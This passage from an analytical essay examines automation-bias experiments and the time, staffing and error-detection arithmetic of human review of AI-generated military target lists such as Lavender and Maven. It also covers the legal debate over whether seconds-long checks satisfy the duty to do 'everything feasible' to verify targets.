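| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
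| Went against their first answer in deciding whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18.3 percentage points for the students and 23.7 for the online group. When it agreed, people almost always kept their first answer, so accuracy would hardly have changed. Over the whole task, the loss was probably about half as large.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about equally to a life-sized robot and to a projected one. Online, people changed their answer in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that responded only in a text box, compared with 67.9 percent for a talking humanoid. The small difference makes the results more relevant to military software, which usually appears as a label or a box on a screen.

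Participants showed automation bias, but deferring to the robot may have been reasonable. They were unsure of what they had seen and could not look again. Students who changed their answers had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not. Nobody told participants how accurate the robot had been in earlier trials, so they had little information from which to discover that it was unreliable.

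Holbrook and colleagues also did not test a human adviser, and people might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often. This is a real possibility because an algorithm and an analyst had nearly the same influence in the West Point results.

More encouragingly, participants were less likely to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, and they were less willing to switch from withdrawing to firing than the reverse. The instructions had warned that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect everyone by always withdrawing. People may therefore be less likely to follow a machine's mistaken advice to strike than its mistaken advice to withdraw. This protects civilians only if the person recognises them as civilians before seeing the machine's label.

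Holbrook and colleagues' participants changed their answers far more often than the West Point cadets did, perhaps partly because they had to rely on memory. In the drone task, people had only an uncertain memory of a symbol, while the cadets' easier aircraft rounds showed a picture with enough detail to identify the plane. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but people would plausibly resist a machine more often when they have good evidence of their own.

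People may also trust a machine to identify a target while doubting its moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood right and wrong. One participant described the system as "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice".

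None of the participants with the robot said they had followed it blindly. But their explanations are weak evidence of how much it influenced them, because people may not notice that advice has changed their minds. Someone who distrusts a robot's moral advice might also accept its identification of a man as a fighter, then base what feels like an independent moral decision on it. Systems such as Lavender and Maven mostly supply identifications of this kind.

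### Checking a suggestion against a document

An analyst with a machine-made target list has a different task, because the recommendation comes first and the evidence is in a file. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a civilian version of this task with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct.

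The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Four of the seven tables used to measure performance had a wrong suggestion. Half of the participants could just mark a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct value.

People who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. They also changed fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. In a regression that adjusted for other differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups.

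It may be reasonable to treat wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad when checking emissions figures, but not when checking targets. If the army wrongly rejects a real fighter, it loses an opportunity, while if it wrongly accepts a civilian, it may kill a family. If rejecting a nomination meant writing a justification or finding a replacement, a target room could become slightly more accurate overall and still approve more civilians. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that no one can avoid work by accepting a suggestion.

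Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the extra work. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of suggestions taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly.

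Some disputed decisions in Gaza involve the same difficulty. An analyst can easily notice that a phone number has two digits in the wrong order, but would find it much harder to notice that an employee of a Hamas-run ministry does not count as a fighter, because every fact in the file may be correct. The file may also lack the necessary evidence, whereas Beck and colleagues' tables contained what participants needed.

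People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. They caught more wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more good ones. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey, which makes it less likely that the questions influenced how people did the task. However, fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because they are more careful people.

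A bonus of only 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and the task may have been too difficult for extra effort to help. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Participants seem to have either judged each table separately or started with opinions about AI that three examples could not change.

The evidence on whether taking more time helps is mixed. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each later one. They averaged 55 seconds both on tables they judged correctly and on tables they got wrong. Once the researchers accounted for other differences, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign people to work quickly or slowly, so the extra time may have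 helped, or the slower participants may have been more careful.

Beck and colleagues' experiment shows how the work of correcting a machine changes what people accept. Because everyone received suggestions, the researchers couldn't measure how accurate people would have been without them, so they can't tell whether seeing the machine's answer made people worse at reading the table.

### When the machine is usually right

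In all these experiments, the machine was wrong about half the time. Military systems are likely to be much more accurate, because an army would not keep using one whose targets were plainly wrong that often. The Israeli army's own check, for example, reportedly found that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time.

Improving a machine's performance could make people worse at checking its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in a medical informatics journal. The studies in the review consistently found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was steadily accurate than when its accuracy varied.

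A plausible reason is that when nine suggestions out of ten are right, an analyst who checks carefully usually finds no mistake and gradually stops expecting one. Frequent mistakes would remind the analyst to keep checking. This may explain why the American artillery targeter stopped questioning Maven's suggestions.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of a machine's errors and still accept fewer wrong suggestions in total if the machine errs less often. In an invented example, reviewers accept 20 percent of the wrong suggestions from a machine that errs half the time, and 60 percent from one that errs one time in ten. Out of 100 suggestions from each machine, they accept ten wrong ones from the first and six from the second. An army can therefore benefit from accurate software even as its people become worse at checking it, but the benefit disappears if the army uses the software to produce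 many more targets.

The opposite reaction also occurs. Beck and colleagues cite research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than humans. A crew that has seen software mark puddles as vehicles may therefore reject a correct warning later. People need to know how often a system is wrong on the kind of target in front of them to rely on it sensibly, and they can't learn that from a few memorable successes or failures.

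### Which experiment resembles which war

The experiments differ in what people could check and whether they formed an opinion before seeing the machine's answer. Both differences matter when comparing live observation with machine-made target lists.

| Experiment | What the person had to go on | When the machine's answer appeared | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A picture, for 10 or 7 seconds | After the person's own answer | A crew that sees the target and then gets a second opinion |
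| Holbrook and colleagues | The memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds | After the person's own answer | A pilot who briefly saw the target before losing the video |
| Beck and colleagues | A table and written rules | Before the person's answer | An analyst with a recommendation and a file |

The aircraft task is the closest match to live observation, but only a partial one. A Ukrainian duty officer may see a coloured frame before deciding what is inside it, and so have no independent first answer to defend. A drone crew can also follow a target for minutes, ask another crew for a different angle, or watch what a person does next. The crew therefore has more evidence than a cadet looking at a still picture, but also more time to become attached to a mistaken belief.

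Asking for a person's answer before showing them the machine's may reduce automation bias. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think before they see an AI recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-reliance in a task about planning healthy meals with interventions that made people reason more deliberately. If this also works for targets, the aircraft and drone experiments had a safeguard that a machine-made list lacks, because they asked for the person's answer first.

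Beck and colleagues' annotators are closer to an analyst who opens an entry on such a list, but their job was easier than that of B., the Israeli officer whose checks took 20 seconds. They spent at least twice as long on average, had the relevant document on the screen and could reject any suggestion. The rate at which cadets or annotators accepted errors cannot be used to estimate the rate in B.'s unit, because he often lacked the information he needed to spot a mistake.

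None of these studies tested errors of omission. In the aircraft experiment, participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not show what happens when a system gives none. This is a serious gap, because reliance on a warning that never came may have contributed to the Minab strike.

The effect of time pressure has been only partly tested. In the original aircraft experiment, participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had tighter conditions, but they also hid a feature and always came last, so the increase might be due to difficulty or tiredness as much as to time. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which limited time made people stick more closely to an AI system's initial suggestion. That is good reason to expect the same problem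 in a hurried target room, but it doesn't establish how large the problem would be.

These studies did not test long lists. Participants handled ten or twelve items, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. An officer who approves dozens of targets a day for weeks may become bored or exhausted, or may come to trust the system because it seldom causes visible problems. Beck and colleagues point out that their own task, with only ten tables, cannot reveal such changes.

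The experiments also leave out the organisation a person works in, including commanders who press for more targets or order staff to accept the machine's answers. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing the effect of such orders with teams in a laboratory. A team experiment could also show whether a second reviewer catches the first reviewer's mistakes or assumes the first has already checked.

Beck and colleagues propose placing deliberate errors throughout a longer task to see whether people notice them. An army could do the same in training by adding files on known civilians to a queue of several hundred targets and counting how many of those files its analysts approve. It could also vary the time allowed, the accuracy of the software and whether analysts judge each file before seeing the recommendation, to learn which of these most affects the number approved.

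## How much a short or a long check can establish

How long an army can spend checking each target depends on how many people it has and how many targets they must check. Testimony about Gaza gives rough figures. Lavender produced up to 37,000 names, and reviews lasted 20 seconds according to one officer, or between three minutes and five hours according to The Washington Post. The Post also reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the target factory.

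### Staffing a list of 37,000 names

| Review time per name | Total work | Work for each of 300 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

The table assumes that the analysts review every name exactly once and do nothing else, but the list gained and lost names as the threshold changed, and the analysts also had to vet buildings. Even so, they clearly had time for three minutes per name, which would have taken each analyst half of one twelve-hour shift. Five hours per name would have taken each analyst about 51 such shifts, or more than seven weeks without a day off.

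The Conversation recounts that in 2023 an Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". A five-hour review of each target was not feasible, though a three-minute one was. The army could also have saved time by reviewing only the targets it was about to attack, which numbered about 430 a day in the first 35 days of the war. If 300 analysts had spent twelve hours a day on this, they could have given each target more than eight hours. They had other duties, but even a tenth of their time would have allowed 50 minutes per target.

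Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the Opinio Juris commentary, calculated from Israeli announcements that the air force struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, and thought careful review at that pace was implausible. By his figures, each lawyer would have nearly 17 minutes per target if they took no breaks. That may be enough time to review a strike on a rocket launcher in a field, but it is very little for one on an apartment block.

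Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in the comments that lawyers do not have to see every file. He thinks it is best for well-trained commanders to bring legal problems to the lawyer. But this works only if somebody has examined the file closely enough to notice a problem.

### Five thousand nominations a day

Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day once the American military had added language models. If each became a nomination for a person to review, one would arrive every 17 seconds. An army could divide the work among many reviewers, though one reviewer alone would have no time to think. At 20 minutes per nomination, the reviews would take 1,667 hours a day. That would require about 70 reviewers on duty at all times, or 210 people across three eight-hour shifts.

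RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Giving each target the same 20-minute review would require about 42 people working at any given time. These are small numbers for a modern army, though each reviewer needs training, and getting a second opinion on every target would double the numbers.

Uneven arrivals are a bigger problem. If half of the 5,000 nominations came in within two hours and the 70 reviewers had to keep up, each nomination would get a little over three minutes. The reviewers could still spend 20 minutes on each if they let a queue build up, but some targets would move away in the meantime. Commanders are therefore most tempted to shorten reviews at the start of a campaign, when they want to hit as much as possible at once.

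Staff can do some of the work in advance. RUSI attributes the hundreds of strikes in the first hours of the Iran campaign to decades of data collection, but someone must still check that the information is current before each strike.

### Pilots' time in Ukraine

Pilots sent three attack drones after the Russian soldier at the tree line. A ten-kilometre flight takes seven to ten minutes, so if each drone flew that far, the pilots spent a combined 21 to 30 minutes on him. That excludes the time spent by the reconnaissance crew who filmed him and the duty officer who entered his coordinates.

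Ukrainian forces can do this thousands of times a day because the crews work in parallel. At 25 minutes each, the 8,300 hits a day recorded in October would take about 3,500 hours of piloting. Divided among an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 crews, that is about 35 to 70 minutes per crew each day. A new target can go to another crew, so the first crew doesn't have to spend less time on its own target.

A target room could do the same by adding analysts. But an FPV drone needs a pilot for most of its flight, so the army cannot remove that time without changing the weapon, whereas it can order an analyst's review cut from five hours to 20 seconds.

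Pilots spend most of the flight navigating and trying to keep the radio link. If the camera shows the target clearly only over the last 500 metres, each pilot has 20 to 30 seconds to look at it, or 60 to 90 seconds in total for three pilots, and they are also aiming during that time. The reconnaissance crew therefore has to do most of the useful checking.

### How many errors a review removes

Review time matters only because it may help people catch mistakes. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) uses "detection rate" to mean the share of wrong nominations that a human reviewer catches. It appears below as *c*, which ranges from 0 (none caught) to 1 (all caught).

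Suppose that 10 percent of nominations are wrong, as the Israeli army's own check of Lavender reportedly found. Out of every 100 nominations, 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If reviewers never reject a correct one, the wrong share of the targets they approve is:

0.1(1 − *c*) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − *c*))

| Share of errors caught (*c*) | Wrong share of approved targets | People wrongly approved from 37,000 names |
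|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 1,850 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 370 |

The last column is not an estimate of deaths, because nobody knows how many people on the list the army attacked. The 10 percent is also uncertain, because the accuracy claim rests on a single test that outsiders cannot verify. Marijn Hoijtink of the research programme Realities of Algorithmic Warfare has expressed concern about the claim.

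The assumption that reviewers never reject a correct nomination is also generous. A reviewer who decided each nomination by tossing a coin would reject half of the errors and half of the real fighters. Half as many people would be wrongly approved, but they would still make up 10 percent of all approvals. To measure how well reviewers work, an army therefore has to count their wrong rejections as well as the errors they catch.

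Checking only that a target is male catches very few errors. Lavender looked for people who resembled known militants, all of whom were men, so most of the people it marked wrongly were probably men too. If 95 percent of them were men, a perfect check of sex would have a *c* of 0.05 and reduce the wrong share from 10 to about 9.5 percent. The check would take analysts 206 hours and remove 185 of the 3,700 wrong names.

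Spending five hours on the same question would not remove any more of them. The analyst would be surer that the voice on the phone was a man's, but no closer to knowing whether he was a fighter.

Lowering the threshold for a target makes the reviewer's task harder. In an example from Wolf, a person with all ten features a program looks for has a 90 percent chance of being a target, while someone with nine may have an 80 percent chance and someone with eight a 70 percent chance. If the army needs more names and accepts people with eight features, three in ten of those added at that level will be wrongly listed. The average for the whole list falls more slowly, so a commander who looks only at the average may miss how poor the newest names are. These names need the most careful review, but they are added when the army wants more targets quickly.

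Wolf argues that the first precaution is to measure the error rate. An army that doesn't know its error rate cannot know how much a longer review would achieve. If 20% of nominations are wrong, halving the errors spares 100 people per 1,000 nominations, compared with five if 1% are wrong. But on a list as long as 37,000 names, halving even a 1% error rate would spare 185 people.

### New evidence and the same evidence again

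Wolf describes two ways a person can catch a machine's error. One is to look at some of the data the machine used and ask whether the result seems plausible. The other is to check a feature the machine did not use. Checking that a target was male is an example of the second, though a poor one.

Rereading the machine's file can reveal a misread phone number or a faulty inference, but it adds no evidence, so it is little help when the file is accurate but misleading. Suppose the program marks a man because he is in a WhatsApp group with militants and often changes his address. An analyst rereading the file will find that both facts are true. The analyst needs another source to learn that the group is for relatives and that the man keeps moving because of the bombing.

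The benefit of a second source depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two intelligence reports based on the same intercepted call, for example, are no better than one. If two checks each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch three-quarters, and the wrong share falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. If the same entries in a shared file mislead both reviewers, the second catches nothing new, and the share stays at the 5.3 percent left after one check.

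When a target was nominated from stored data, a live view adds new evidence. The observer may see that the house is empty or that the supposed weapons store is a bakery. A live view adds less when software such as Avengers nominated the target from the same video, because the operator reinterprets the picture but has only the evidence the software used. Flying closer or asking for a second camera angle would provide new evidence.

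Observers' expectations can also make a live check less independent than it seems, as happened when they followed the white Corolla in Kabul.

In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that users cross-check a machine's output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never rely on it alone. A reviewer who spends an hour on the machine's file but consults no other intelligence would not meet that recommendation.

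### What a live view leaves open

An observer with a clear picture can usually confirm that an object is a tank or that a man is in a courtyard, but can seldom see whether the man belongs to an armed group. Wolf distinguishes the features that make somebody a lawful target from proxy features that tend to go with them. An observer who sees a man carrying ammunition for an armed group is seeing conduct that may make him a target. A uniform is a proxy for membership of an army, but usually a very reliable one. Frequent changes of address are a weak proxy, and aerial video cannot make them more reliable evidence.

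Wolf also distinguishes between deciding that a person belongs to a class of targets and finding that person. Watching a house helps mainly with finding the person.

Suppose 90 percent of the people on a list are fighters, and the tracked person is still at home in 80 percent of strikes. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 72 percent of strikes hit a fighter. Live observation might raise the at-home figure to 98 percent, which would raise the share of strikes that hit a fighter to 88 percent. Even perfect knowledge of who was at home could not raise that share above 90 percent, because one person in ten on the list is not a fighter.

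Observers are better placed to find reasons to stop a strike than to confirm that a man belongs to an armed group. They may see children, a red cross on a vehicle or a man with his hands up, and any of these can matter even if the nomination was correct. A drone crew may therefore prevent civilian deaths without learning anything about a man's membership.

### Whether seconds can be "everything feasible"

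Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and lawyers disagree about whether a check lasting seconds can meet that duty. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (International Law Studies, 2025), Dorsey and Bo argue that AI decision-support systems do more than help a human decide. Drawing on reported Israeli practice, they say that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can reduce or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. They are most concerned about how these factors together affect the duty to take precautions. A reviewer may have too little time and too much trust in the machine to catch an error.

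Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of attacks planned with AI can make meaningful precautions "difficult or impossible". The ICRC accepts that commanders may use such systems and that careful use may reduce civilian harm, but it says a person who attacks solely on a machine's output acts as a "human rubber stamp". It also recommends "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation. Neither organisation's argument requires a check to last a fixed number of minutes.

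Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar, defends the army's process. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, he describes analysts' identification of a target as part of a "wider and longer targeting process", in which legal advisers later check the facts and whether an attack would be lawful. He and Gal Dahan made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024). As Elliott summarises it, they regard the use of tools like Lavender as a very preliminary step, after which lawyers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a target room. Mimran also says that these reviewers sometimes reject targets and send them back.

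This reply is serious because the Protocol sets no minimum time and its duty covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack. If one analyst has spent a day establishing that a man is a commander, a colleague who takes 20 seconds to confirm the file is complete has done nothing wrong. A tank firing at troops in plain view doesn't need a long investigation either. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the idea that one fixed level of certainty is enough for attacking any target. Requiring a fixed number of minutes for every check would be an even cruder rule.

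The reply helps only if someone else in the process had checked whether the man was a fighter. According to the insiders, the main steps left for targets marked as junior militants were checking the target's sex and estimating civilian deaths, and neither could show whether a man was a fighter. Mimran describes stages that could have caught the error, but if the insiders are right, officers skipped those stages or brought no new information to them.

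Elliott and Cox also disagree about how separate the stages should be. Mimran and Dahan describe a tool called Fire Factory as combining target development with the analysis of which weapons to use. Elliott thinks this removes a safeguard, because in his view those who carry out strikes should not also decide who the targets are. Cox answers that intelligence and operations staff work together for good reason, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. The staff could work together and still keep the check independent if the person checking the target examined the evidence before hearing the others' conclusion.

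Wolf argues that a precaution is "feasible" when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, including delay, staff time and missed targets. This test can be used to judge a particular short check. For the 37,000 names, lengthening the check from 20 seconds to three minutes would have added about 1,640 hours of work, or five and a half for each of 300 analysts. That is a small burden if the extra time would have spared even a few dozen people. If the file held nothing that could expose the errors, the extra minutes would have achieved little, and the army should have used the time to check a second source.

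Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, warn that under standards of this kind, if every army works at machine speed, a check of a few seconds may start to look like all that anyone could reasonably do, and commanders may cite the tempo they chose as the reason they could not check. Wolf's test is open to that abuse because it counts delay as a military disadvantage. But a commander who applied it honestly would also have to count the larger number of people a faster system puts at risk, and consider a slower method or a shorter list.

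Judging the whole process can also count against an army. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former American target analyst who told a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. He said staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and updated even those far too slowly. This is one man's allegation, though it fits the reporting on the school in Minab. If senior officers knew the records were out of date, checking the same records for longer on the day of the strike would not have met the duty to verify.
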